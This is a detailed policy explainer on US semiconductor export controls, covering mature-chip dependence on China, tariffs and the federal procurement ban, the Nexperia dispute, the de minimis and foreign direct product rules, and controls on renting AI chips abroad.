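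American companies still bought few chips from Chinese-owned foundries in 2024, when BIS surveyed 97 large users. BIS's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors* estimates that at least two thirds of their products contained such a chip, but these chips made up only 2.8 per cent of all the chips by number and 1.3 per cent by value. The average car had more than 1,700 chips, so a 2.8 per cent share would mean about 48 from Chinese-owned foundries, and a shortage of any one of them could delay production if the carmaker had no substitute. In a separate survey, chip suppliers had no other foundry available for 31 per cent of the chips they sourced from Chinese-owned ones.

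Export controls are the wrong tool for this problem, because the fear is about American imports of Chinese chips. If the United States stopped selling mature chips to China, Chinese buyers would turn to Chinese factories, giving them more customers and more money to expand. American companies could still buy as many Chinese chips as they liked. Putting a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List doesn't stop Americans from buying its products either.

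Withholding equipment for mature plants would do more because it could slow the growth of Chinese capacity. But Rhodium Group calls export controls the "messier option" for mature chips. The United States already has trouble persuading allies to restrict tools for advanced production, and Dutch and German officials have argued that wider controls speed up China's effort to replace foreign suppliers.

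### Upgrading a mature plant

Some supporters of wider controls worry more about what mature factories could make later than about the chips they make today. The immersion machines on a 28-nanometre line can also print 7-nanometre chips, so the owner could convert the line.

This argument is a serious one only for some plants. Chipmakers generally started using immersion machines at about 45 nanometres, so a factory that makes power chips at 180 nanometres has none to convert. Conversion is most plausible between 20 and 40 nanometres, where, according to Rhodium Group, China was adding capacity fastest for the more interchangeable kinds of mature chip. Civilian demand is also strongest in that range. Engineers call 28 nanometres the "forever node" because it is cheap and good enough for many cars and industrial machines.

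A line converted to make advanced chips also needs better etching, deposition and inspection tools, many of which BIS already controls. Officials can make conversion harder by withholding those tools while letting the plant keep making car chips. Congress could tighten controls on lithography machines through the MATCH Act. The risk of conversion justifies controlling equipment, but it is no reason to stop selling China finished mature chips.

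### Tariffs and the procurement ban

The United States can address the fear of dependence with two tools that act directly on imports of Chinese chips. One is a tariff under section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets USTR respond to unfair foreign practices. USTR opened an investigation into "foundational", or mature, chips in December 2024, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *USTR Schedules Additional Section 301 Tariffs on Chinese Semiconductors*. A year later, USTR found that China's pursuit of dominance had created dependence that Beijing could exploit, and pointed to China's export restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony.

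The tariff that followed has no effect yet, because USTR's *Notice of Action* (2025) sets the rate at zero until 23 June 2027. The new rate will be announced at least 30 days before that date and will be added to the 50 per cent tariff that already applies to Chinese semiconductors. *Blank Slate or Bargaining Chip?*, published by the legal news service JD Supra, calls the open rate a bargaining chip for trade talks. That may be useful to negotiators, but a company deciding whether to move its orders out of China does not know what staying will cost.

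A tariff on chips also misses most of the trade. An importer pays 50 cents on a one-dollar Chinese chip that arrives loose, but the tariff on semiconductors doesn't apply if a factory abroad has already soldered the chip into an engine controller. Rhodium Group points out that most Chinese chips reach the United States inside other products, so a tariff would have to cover those products to change what manufacturers buy.

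The federal procurement ban covers mature chips. From 23 December 2027, section 5949 of the defence authorisation law for 2023 bars federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from SMIC, YMTC, CXMT or other companies that officials determine to have ties to the Chinese government or another government of concern. For critical systems, the ban also covers some products that contain no such chip. The FAR Council, which writes federal purchasing rules, published *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), which gives the example of a ground station that has no such chip but controls a drone that does. The agency could not buy the ground station.

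The proposed rule would require sellers to make a "reasonable inquiry" into their chips, certify the result and report any banned chip within 72 hours of finding it. Agencies could keep existing equipment and buy spare parts for it. Commercial products with no alternative source would get an extra year, and agency heads could grant waivers of up to two years at a time. The FAR Council estimates the rule would cost $530 million in the first year and about $1.86 billion over ten years.

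Many sellers will struggle with the inquiry. In BIS's survey, 44 per cent of companies could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese-owned foundries. Chips often have no visible sign of who made them, and distributors may not know.

The ban may still affect far more than government purchases. Sales into government supply chains made up only 10 per cent of the surveyed companies' product sales, but 72 per cent of their products had some government use. A company that sells the same router to the army and to a bank will probably remove the Chinese chips from both, because making two versions is expensive. It could instead stop selling to the government. Neither a tariff nor a purchasing ban creates a new supplier, so both work better if subsidies or higher prices lead companies outside China to build the missing capacity.

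### Nexperia

In late 2025 a shortage of cheap chips from Nexperia, a Dutch company, stopped car production. Nexperia makes diodes, transistors and similar parts, many of which cost a few cents. It makes many of its wafers in Germany and Britain, but before the dispute over control of the company, about 70 per cent of its shipments came from a packaging and testing plant in Dongguan, China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Nexperia's owner is the Chinese company Wingtech, which BIS put on the Entity List in December 2024.

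On 29 September 2025 BIS issued its rule on companies at least half owned by listed ones, which extended the restrictions on Wingtech to Nexperia. The next day the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take power over Nexperia's major decisions, saying it feared Europe would lose technology and production capacity. On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. Three days later an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng. The Dutch headquarters then stopped sending wafers to Dongguan.

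Carmakers ran short of Nexperia's chips within weeks. Honda halted a plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada, and it expected the shortage to reduce its annual operating profit by about $1 billion. Other companies made similar chips, but carmakers have to test a substitute before using it in a brake or an airbag, and no other supplier could quickly match Nexperia's volumes.

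In November, China began to exempt exports for civilian use after President Trump met President Xi, BIS suspended its ownership rule, and the Dutch government suspended its order. Nexperia stayed divided, and its Chinese business found other sources of wafers and had largely rebuilt its supply chain by September 2026.

In November 2026 the Dutch company Nexperia said it was seeking $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese Nexperia entities for building a competing supply chain (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). Chinese state media also reported the lawsuit. Wingtech denied the claims and accused the court-appointed managers of discriminating against Chinese investors (Global Times, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, 2026). A week later the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to drop some of its claims in China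 or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said that it would appeal and that the order had no legal effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026).

People who fear dependence on Chinese chips see the shortage as proof that Beijing can stop foreign factories by withholding parts worth cents. Wingtech and the Chinese government blame the Dutch intervention, since the chips had shipped normally until then. Opponents of wider export controls can point to the American ownership rule, which brought a maker of ordinary diodes under restrictions aimed at its parent and helped set off a crisis that mostly hurt carmakers in friendly countries.

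All three have a point, but a simple story about Chinese coercion fits the order of events least well, because Beijing acted after the American rule and the Dutch seizure. Beijing did show, however, that it could turn an ownership dispute into a car shortage within a month.

The measures meant to reduce dependence on Chinese chips would have done little to prevent this disruption. BIS's survey classified chips by where the foundry made the wafer, so a Nexperia diode made in Hamburg and packaged in Dongguan would not have counted towards the 1.3 per cent it recorded as Chinese. Nexperia is also not among the chipmakers named in Section 5949. To protect itself, a carmaker would have needed a second approved supplier or a few months' stock of the parts, which cost almost nothing to store.

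The managers of the Dutch company Nexperia are looking for investors in a majority or minority stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). The size of the stake matters because the restrictions on Wingtech will again apply to Nexperia if BIS lets the suspension of its ownership rule lapse in January 2027 while Wingtech still owns at least half of the company.

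## Reaching goods made abroad: the de minimis and foreign direct product rules

When BIS puts a company such as Wingtech on the Entity List, suppliers need a licence only for goods that are subject to the EAR. These include American goods anywhere in the world and anything in the United States, even if it is only passing through. A diode from Hamburg or a processor from Taiwan that never enters the country can also be subject to the EAR under two rules. The de minimis rule covers foreign-made items that contain enough controlled American content, while the foreign direct product rule covers those made with certain technology, software or equipment, even if the finished item contains nothing American.

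Both rules determine only whether the United States claims authority over an item. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (2026), the part of the EAR that contains them, warns against confusing that claim with a licence requirement. An H200 shipped directly from Taiwan to a German company in Germany is subject to the EAR but ordinarily needs no licence. Because the chip is still subject to the EAR, the German company would need a licence to resell it to China.

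### Counting American content

For most destinations, including China, a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if controlled American content makes up more than 25 per cent of its value. The limit is 10 per cent for a few heavily sanctioned countries, such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea. For certain goods and destinations, any amount of the specified American content brings the item under the EAR.

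"Controlled" content means American parts, software or technology that would need a licence to go to the same destination as the finished product. The same machine can therefore have a different percentage of controlled content for each customer. BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* tell companies to value this content at fair market value.

Suppose a German company sells an X-ray scanner for car parts at $2 million. It contains $420,000 of American signal converters that need a licence for China, and $400,000 of ordinary American pumps and cables that don't. For a Chinese customer the sum is:

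420,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 21 per cent

The scanner is below the limit, so the de minimis rule does not make it subject to the EAR. If the company cuts its price to $1.6 million, the share rises to 26.25 per cent and the scanner becomes subject. For a buyer in North Korea the pumps and cables count too, which brings the share at the original price to 41 per cent, above the 10 per cent limit. The company must keep a record of how it calculated the share. It can skip the calculation if the finished scanner would not need a licence for its destination, according to BIS's *Guidelines for De Minimis Rules* (2025).

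BIS has used a zero de minimis level for chipmaking equipment. One such rule covers older immersion lithography machines going to a plant that makes advanced logic chips, but it does not apply if the country that first exported the machine also controls it. BIS notes that Japan began to do so in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024, so the rule no longer affects machines from the only two countries that make them. The November 2026 control on data centres also has a zero de minimis level. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that an American chip stays under that control even inside a foreign-made server.

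The de minimis rule is of little use against AI chips themselves. Controlled American parts make up almost none of a processor made in Taiwan, even if Nvidia designed it.

### The foreign direct product test

BIS avoids this problem by asking how a company made the item. There are several versions of the foreign direct product rule, and an exporter can apply any of them in the same order:

1. Establish which American technology, software or equipment the maker used. It is enough if the item is the direct product of American technology or software listed in the rule, or if it comes from a plant, or an essential machine in a plant, that is itself such a direct product.
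2. Identify the product. Some versions cover any item, while others cover only certain entries on the control list, such as AI chips.
3. Find out where the product is going and who is involved in the sale.
4. Ask what the exporter knew. Most versions apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the destination, buyer or use.

If the item meets every part of the test, it is subject to the EAR, and the exporter then looks up whether it needs a licence.

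BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines a direct product as the "immediate product" of using technology or software. If engineers use American plans to build an etching machine, the machine is the direct product of those plans. A chip that passes through the machine can also qualify, because the machine is essential to producing it. A phone generally does not qualify just because it contains the chip.

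The Federal Register's *Foreign-Direct Product Rules* (2022) records BIS's view that essential equipment includes any equipment involved in any stage of production, including testing. The equipment need not come from the United States. An inspection machine that a Japanese company builds from listed American technology can bring a Taiwanese chip under the EAR.

### From national-security goods to Huawei

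The oldest version of the foreign direct product rule covers a foreign-made product only if the control list restricts that product for national-security reasons, the maker used sensitive American technology or software, and the product is going to China or another country in certain groups. The rule applies regardless of what the exporter knew about the buyer. The list did not restrict ordinary phone processors for national-security reasons, so the rule did not cover them.

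After BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, American companies needed a licence to supply it. But Huawei designed its own phone processors, and TSMC made them in Taiwan with hardly any controlled American content. Neither the de minimis rule nor the existing foreign direct product rule stopped TSMC from delivering them.

BIS closed this route in two steps. In May 2020 it extended its authority to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American equipment. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei and ended deliveries that September. But Huawei could still buy finished chips that another company, such as Taiwan's MediaTek, had designed for general sale. In August 2020 BIS dropped the requirement that the design be Huawei's. The rule has since applied whenever an exporter knows that Huawei is a party to the sale, or that the item will go into something Huawei makes,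 buys or orders. BIS marks Huawei and its listed affiliates with "footnote 1" on the Entity List to show that this version of the rule applies to them.

The effect on Huawei was severe. It sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, in November 2020, and its revenue fell by about 29 per cent in 2021, though part of that fall came from the sale. Huawei later made a partial recovery by turning to SMIC for chips.

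### From one company to whole classes of goods

In October 2022 BIS applied the same method to technologies as well as named companies. The advanced computing rule covered foreign-made AI chips going to China. The supercomputer rule covered any item made with the listed technology, software or equipment if it was bound for a supercomputer there. BIS also marked 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List with "footnote 4", which works much like footnote 1. In October 2023 it added 13 entities involved in developing AI chips.

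At first, a foreign-made AI chip was subject to the advanced computing rule only if it was going to China. By 2024 the rule also covered other countries of concern and companies headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, wherever they operated, according to BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024). The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended it to every destination. When BIS rescinded most of that rule in November 2026, it kept the worldwide scope, which Morrison Foerster calls a major development. However, BIS removed the entry for model weights, so a separate foreign direct product rule for weights no longer covers anything.

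The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found that Chinese chipmakers were still buying machines that foreign companies had made with American technology, or that could not run without chips made with American tools. In December 2024 it added two versions of the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment. One covers more advanced machines going to any arms-embargoed country or Macau. The other covers a wider range of machines for chipmakers that BIS has marked with "footnote 5", including SMIC. BIS has since extended the second version to any plant making advanced logic chips or DRAM in an arms-embargoed country or Macau.

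The table shows the versions that matter for chips. BIS has others for satellites, military goods, Russia and Iran.

| Version | Year | Foreign-made products | Destination, buyer or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Before 2020 | Items restricted for national-security reasons | China and other countries in Groups D:1, E:1 and E:2 |
| Footnote 1 | 2020 | Any item | Huawei and its listed affiliates |
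| Footnote 4 | 2022 | Any item | Marked Chinese organisations in supercomputing, AI and chip design |
| Advanced computing | 2022 | AI chips, HBM, computers containing AI chips, and related technology | China at first, anywhere since January 2025 |
| Supercomputer | 2022 | Any item | A supercomputer in China or Macau |
| Equipment | 2024 | More advanced chipmaking machines | Arms-embargoed countries and Macau |
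| Footnote 5 | 2024 | Most other listed chipmaking machines | Marked chipmakers, and plants in those countries that make advanced logic chips or DRAM |

"Any item" in the table still means an item made with the technology, software or equipment that the rule specifies.

### Why almost every chip qualifies

A modern chip passes through hundreds of machines, and the foreign direct product rule can apply if just one of them qualifies. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA supply equipment to nearly every large chip factory in the world, including those that make mature chips. To avoid the rule, a foundry would have to replace every such machine, and its packaging and testing companies would have to do the same, because BIS counts packaging and testing as part of production. Most chip designers also use American software.

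The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded from supply chain data that it could presume any chip had been made with at least one qualifying American tool. A Taiwanese microcontroller for a Chinese washing machine therefore meets the manufacturing part of the foreign direct product test, but a version of the rule covers it only if the buyer or the use meets that version's conditions.

The presumption matters more for equipment. Both December 2024 versions cover a machine that merely contains a chip made with qualifying tools. Suppose a South-East Asian company builds an etching machine from its own designs, with no American technology. It controls the machine with a two-dollar processor from a Taiwanese factory, which inspected the processor on a KLA machine. Because of that inspection, the whole etching machine, which may cost several million dollars, can be subject to the EAR.

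BIS made its presumption an official warning to exporters. If a foreign-made machine is of a listed type and contains at least one chip, the seller must treat it as probably covered and investigate before shipping it. All modern etching machines need chips, so in practice the warning applies to almost every machine of the listed types. BIS also set a zero de minimis level for listed machines that contain a controlled American chip. Otherwise, a toolmaker might have avoided the controls by replacing its Taiwanese processor with an American one, since an American chip is not a foreign direct product.

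### An AI chip designed in Shanghai

Suppose a Shanghai company that is not on the Entity List designs a data-centre chip with a TPP of 6,000. It wants TSMC to make the chip in Taiwan and deliver it to Shanghai.

TSMC's factory uses American equipment, and a TPP of 6,000 puts the chip under 3A090.a. The advanced computing rule applies to any destination, and TSMC knows what it is sending and where. The chip is therefore subject to the EAR, although a Chinese company designed it and a Taiwanese one made it. TSMC needs a licence to fill the order because China is an arms-embargoed country. The easier review that BIS introduced in January 2026 does not cover shipments from Taiwan, so BIS would presume denial.

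The headquarters rule would still apply if the chip were delivered to the designer's subsidiary in Germany. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed this in May. The designer's own plans can also be subject to the EAR, because the advanced computing rule covers technology that a Chinese company develops for making AI chips if the company used listed American software to develop it.

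If the same company orders a simple 28-nanometre controller for washing machines, the result is different. TSMC still uses American equipment, but the controller is not an AI chip, the buyer is not on the Entity List, and no supercomputer is involved. None of the versions applies, so TSMC needs no American licence. (For a finer process, it would first have to overcome the presumption that it is making an AI chip.)

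It would need a licence for the same controller if BIS had marked the buyer with footnote 4. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* notes that foundries need a licence before sending chips to the companies BIS marked in October 2023. The requirement applies to those buyers regardless of the chips' performance.

### An etching machine from Japan, then Malaysia

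The December 2024 rules treat 33 countries more favourably. Most are in Europe, but the list also includes Japan, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose them because their governments belong to international export-control groups and have the legal power to control the equipment themselves. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia were not on the list.

Suppose a Japanese company wants to sell an advanced etching machine to a Chinese plant that makes 7-nanometre chips, and the equipment rule covers that type of machine. The machine contains a processor from Taiwan, so it meets the manufacturing part of the test. The company also knows the machine is going to China, so the machine is subject to the EAR. But the company needs no American licence, because it is exporting from a listed country and has no Chinese parent. It may need a Japanese licence, since Japan controls advanced chipmaking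 equipment. If Japan approves the sale, BIS cannot use the equipment rule to block it.

Suppose the company instead makes the same machine in Malaysia and ships it from there to the same customer. The machine is still subject to the EAR, but the exclusion depends on the country of export, and Malaysia is not on the list. Unless Malaysia has equivalent controls of its own, the company needs a licence, which BIS would presumably refuse for an advanced Chinese plant.

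Under the footnote 5 rule, an exporter's ownership also affects whether it needs a licence for less advanced machines. A Malaysian company exporting to SMIC from Malaysia needs a licence for most covered machines. A Japanese-owned plant in Malaysia needs one only for machines in entry 3B993, which includes the older immersion lithography tools. A South Korean exporter also needs a licence only for 3B993 machines, and only if South Korea does not have equivalent controls on them. To limit the unfairness, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case when a foreign machine that does the same job needs no licence.

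Being on the list does not exempt Japan from the other versions of the rule. Footnotes 1 and 4 and the advanced computing rule still apply there, according to *FDPR Foreign Direct Product Rule Expansion* (2026), a guide from the Japanese company TIMEWELL. A Japanese supplier may therefore be free to sell a machine to one Chinese company but need an American licence to sell Huawei a much simpler part.

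### The penalties for Seagate and Applied Materials

In April 2023 BIS imposed a $300 million penalty on Seagate, an American maker of hard disk drives, for breaking the Huawei rule. Between August 2020 and September 2021, Seagate had sold Huawei more than 7.4 million drives worth about $1.1 billion. Seagate had become Huawei's only supplier of hard disk drives after its two rivals, Western Digital and Toshiba, stopped selling to the company.

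Seagate had decided that the rule did not cover its drives. BIS said the company had considered only the last stage of manufacturing when it should have considered the whole process. Seagate's factories used laser inspection machines that were direct products of listed American technology, and BIS held that these machines were essential. Even a small amount of such equipment can therefore bring a product under the rule.

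The penalty was the largest that BIS had ever imposed on its own, and more than twice what BIS estimated Seagate had made in profit on the sales. Seagate could pay over five years and had to undergo three audits. BIS also issued a suspended order cutting the company off from American exports, which it could activate if Seagate broke the terms.

Seagate was a fairly easy target because it was an American company, it had sold openly to a customer that BIS had named, and its competitors' withdrawal made its sales conspicuous.

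Applied Materials began building some machines in the United States, finished them in South Korea, and wrongly treated them as South Korean. Wiggin and Dana's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action* explains that its staff had borrowed a customs test, under which goods change origin once a factory has "substantially transformed" them, and concluded that neither the de minimis nor the foreign direct product rule applied. The company's South Korean subsidiary sent, or tried to send, about $126.3 million of equipment to SMIC between November 2020 and July 2022. In February 2026 BIS announced a penalty of about $252 million, twice the value of the equipment.

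### What the seller can know

The foreign direct product rules are weakest when the seller does not know who the real buyer is. Everyone involved knew that TSMC used American tools and that Huawei was on the Entity List, yet TSMC's dies ended up in Huawei's Ascend chips because another Chinese company had placed the order. A broader rule would not have helped TSMC identify the real customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security has reported persistent attempts to obtain chips through intermediaries and shell companies.

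BIS has responded by reducing what a seller has to prove. A toolmaker no longer has to trace the history of each processor in its machine, because BIS presumes that an American tool was involved. A supplier can also sign a voluntary certificate that its product would be subject to the EAR if it went to certain buyers or destinations. BIS can notify a company directly that its foreign-made goods are covered, and can do so by telephone if a letter follows within two working days.

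These measures help with technical facts, which stay the same however often a product changes hands, but they help less with identifying the final buyer. A factory that sells to a distributor in Singapore may have no sign that the distributor is working for someone else. If the factory had no reason to know, it has not broken the knowledge-based rules. BIS then has to pursue the distributor, which may close before investigators reach it.

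### Companies that don't depend on American suppliers

The rules also rely on foreign companies to obey American law in their own countries. BIS may send officials abroad to inspect goods and ask questions, but it requires them to act with care there and to follow local law as far as possible. In practice, the officials need the host government and the company to cooperate.

Most large companies have a strong reason to comply. TSMC could not run its factories for long without American spare parts, software and service. BIS could do far more damage to TSMC by cutting off those supplies than by fining it.

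SMIC has much less to lose, because BIS already restricts most of what it would buy for its advanced plants. It uses American machines to make Huawei's Ascend chips, so under the footnote 1 rule it needs an American licence to deliver them to Huawei, even though both companies are in China. In May 2025 BIS warned that Ascend chips had probably been made in breach of American rules and that companies using them risked penalties. The warning may discourage a data centre in Malaysia from buying the chips, but it gives SMIC little reason to stop making them. To limit SMIC's production, BIS has to rely on withholding new machines, parts and service.

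### Designing out American content

Foreign companies can also avoid the rules by using fewer American goods, as happened with satellites. In 1999 the United States moved commercial satellites to its list of military goods, where even a small American part could bring a foreign satellite under American control. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space developed a satellite that it advertised as free of such parts, and China launched several. American suppliers lost sales, and the United States moved most commercial satellites back to the EAR in 2014.

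The de minimis rule creates a similar incentive because a small change in parts can be enough to free a product from control. At the German scanner's lower price, replacing $20,000 of American converters with Japanese ones would bring the controlled share down to exactly 25 per cent, which the rule allows. An American supplier would then lose business, and the control would not keep the scanner from China.

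Avoiding the foreign direct product rule is much harder than avoiding the de minimis rule, because a single qualifying machine is enough to bring a chip under it. But each expansion of the rule also increases the incentive to avoid it, because a factory without American technology could sell to Huawei and everyone else without a US license. Chinese toolmakers have the strongest reason to develop equipment for such a factory, and Chinese chipmakers would be their first customers.

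Toolmakers elsewhere have a much easier option than finding a processor made without American machines. A Japanese company with a plant in Malaysia, for example, can move production of its advanced etching machines to Japan and keep selling them to China without an American licence, provided that the Japanese government approves. This works only while BIS keeps Japan on its list of exempt countries.

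## Reaching users abroad: remote access, third countries and ownership

A rule that covers a chip only until its first sale can miss the people who end up using it. A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips can rent them from a data centre in Malaysia, have a dealer in a third country buy them and ship them on, or order them through a subsidiary that is not on any export-control list. Renting is the easiest because it requires no smuggling. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on the Entity List, rented access to Nvidia's A100s through third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies.

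Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, may have combined two of these routes. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, it rents computing power in South-East Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and investigators also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of the company. Shipping the chips to China without a licence would have been plainly illegal, but lawyers disagree about whether renting them out was illegal.

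### The tiers and caps of the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to cover every third country at once. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended the licence requirement for AI chips to the whole world, then relaxed it by country:

- Companies based in the United States or 18 close partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally buy chips for use in those places without an individual licence.
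- Arms-embargoed countries and Macau remained under the existing near-ban.
- Every other country, including India, Israel, Poland and Malaysia, had a cap.

The cap was 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, or about 49,900 H100s. BIS told exporters in published answers that chips approved under an ordinary licence counted against the host country's cap, but chips for certain authorised companies did not. A company could seek authorised status for a single country and get its own allowance there, rising to the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. Companies from the first group could instead seek worldwide status, which required them to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in first-group countries and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside the group. Small orders were exempt, up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer (Faegre Drinker, 2025),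 or about 1,700 H100s.

A cap limits smuggling even when officials can't tell honest buyers from dishonest ones, because smugglers can't take more chips out of a country than it receives. The cap also limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent in that country. Since authorised companies could buy far more chips, the rule gave data-centre owners a reason to accept American security requirements.

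The Morrison Foerster alert on the November 2026 rule mentions protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The tiers split the European Union, with ten members in the first group and seventeen under caps, although goods move freely between them. The caps were also small compared with what some governments wanted to build. In May 2025, Reuters reported a draft agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, about ten times what the country's cap allowed over three years.

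Portugal had reason to object to a quota designed to stop chips from being diverted through other countries. But a rule that covers only the countries where diversion is known to happen gives dealers a reason to move to another one. The choice between a broad quota and a targeted rule depends on how quickly officials can notice such a move and respond.

### Eighteen months in limbo

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but the rule was not formally rescinded until November 2026. In between, companies were unsure whether an older and more important control still applied. This was the headquarters rule of November 2023, which covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that, for the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion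 Rule had moved this requirement to another part of the regulations. An exporter could argue that if BIS was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, the headquarters requirement had lapsed too.

BIS rejected that reading in guidance issued on 31 May 2026, more than a year after it had stopped enforcing the rule. Crowell & Moring describe the guidance as resolving an ambiguity that the rollback had created. In BIS's view, therefore, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore had needed a licence throughout.

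### Licences for five countries

The rule of 19 November 2026 replaced the worldwide system with a short list of countries. It restored the earlier licence requirements for countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of what the Bureau of Industry and Security calls a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

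Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files reports. The exemption makes some sense for enforcement, because American officials can far more easily inspect an American company's records and fine it. It also gives American cloud companies an advantage in five growing markets, which a local company with a clean record may reasonably see as protectionism.

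Some host governments had already begun to act. In July 2025, Malaysia started requiring permits for exports and transshipments of American AI chips. Singapore's government confirmed in November 2026 that it had investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia. But these countries also want the investment that data centres bring, and many of the customers are Chinese. BIS is also putting pressure on them by saying it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower status in the export-control system.

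Dealers can still move to countries where they don't need a licence. The Philippines, for example, is neither one of the five nor in the restored groups, so a dealer there could buy H200s for a local customer without one. Shipping them on to China would be illegal, but BIS could act only if it discovered the shipment.

### How section 744.24 controls rented chips

For remote access, BIS left the rental service itself alone and controlled the chips that make it possible. Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, a supplier needs a licence to send AI chips to a data centre abroad if all of these are true:

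1. The items are AI chips or computers containing them, or related software and technology. Loose HBM is not covered.
2. The data centre will provide computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau.
3. That computing power exceeds 12 million TPP in total.
4. The supplier has "knowledge" of all this when it makes the sale.

The requirement also covers indirect access, so it still applies when a Singaporean reseller rents the chips and sublets them to a company in Shenzhen. BIS expects suppliers and data centres to investigate who owns their customers. It reviews applications case by case.

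The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If linked centres were not counted together, an operator could split a large cluster among four buildings and keep each under the limit.

The EAR also treat a change in an item's user or use within a foreign country as a transfer. Suppose a Malaysian operator buys 2,000 H200s for local banks, loses the contract and rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company. The operator needs a licence even though the chips stay in the same racks, and even if it bought them second-hand and never dealt with Nvidia.

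Data centres that already provided this much computing power before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which probably matter more to a growing operator than a fine because it will soon need newer chips.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that people see online. This spares shopping and social-media companies, but the same chips can train a language model. A data-centre operator may have trouble telling the two uses apart without looking closely at what its customer runs, and many customers forbid that.

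### How much 12 million TPP is

An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H200s

Nvidia's B200, with a TPP of 36,000, reaches it much sooner:

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

A frontier training cluster with 100,000 B200s has a combined TPP of 3.6 billion, or 300 times the threshold. Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, 757 H200s would need more than ten years to carry out 10^26 training operations.

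The limit looks less strict when compared with what an efficient Chinese developer needs. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a combined TPP of about 32 million, so renting the same cluster abroad would now require a licence. But DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, and a cluster of 757 H200s, just under the threshold, could do that much work in about five months. The rule therefore blocks frontier training at a single site but only slows the training of a model like V3.

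It does even less to restrict the running of finished models. A developer that trains one model across several sites has to connect them, which may make them linked data centres, but copies of a finished model can run separately. A Chinese company could rent 300 B200s from each of ten unconnected operators and run its model on 3,000 chips, with no operator above the limit. Anyone who worries most about how many AI hackers a country can run would want a limit on each customer's total across all suppliers, but no supplier could apply that without knowing what the customer rents elsewhere.

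The table shows how the rules combine when none of the companies is on the Entity List or has military customers, and no data centre is linked to another.

| Arrangement | Licence |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company's German subsidiary buys 100 B200s | Required, with a presumption of denial |
| A German company rents 300 B200s in Germany to a Chinese company | Not required |
| A German company rents 400 B200s in Germany to a Chinese company | Required, with case-by-case review |
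| A Malaysian company buys 100 B200s for Malaysian customers | Required because of the destination |
| An American company installs 100 B200s in Malaysia for Malaysian customers | Not required if the exporter files reports |
| An American company rents 400 B200s in Malaysia to a Chinese company | Required, with case-by-case review |

A Chinese company can thus rent chips in Germany without a licence, though its subsidiary there would probably be refused permission to buy a third as many. The difference makes some sense, because an operator can cut off a customer's access, while an owner can ship the chips elsewhere.

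### Whether earlier rentals were already illegal

In the same rule, BIS made claims implying that some data centres that had served Chinese companies before November 2026 had needed licences all along. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "contestable". In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley concludes that American controls did not bar such access before the new rule, citing BIS advisory opinions from 2009 and 2014 that put cloud computing capacity outside the EAR.

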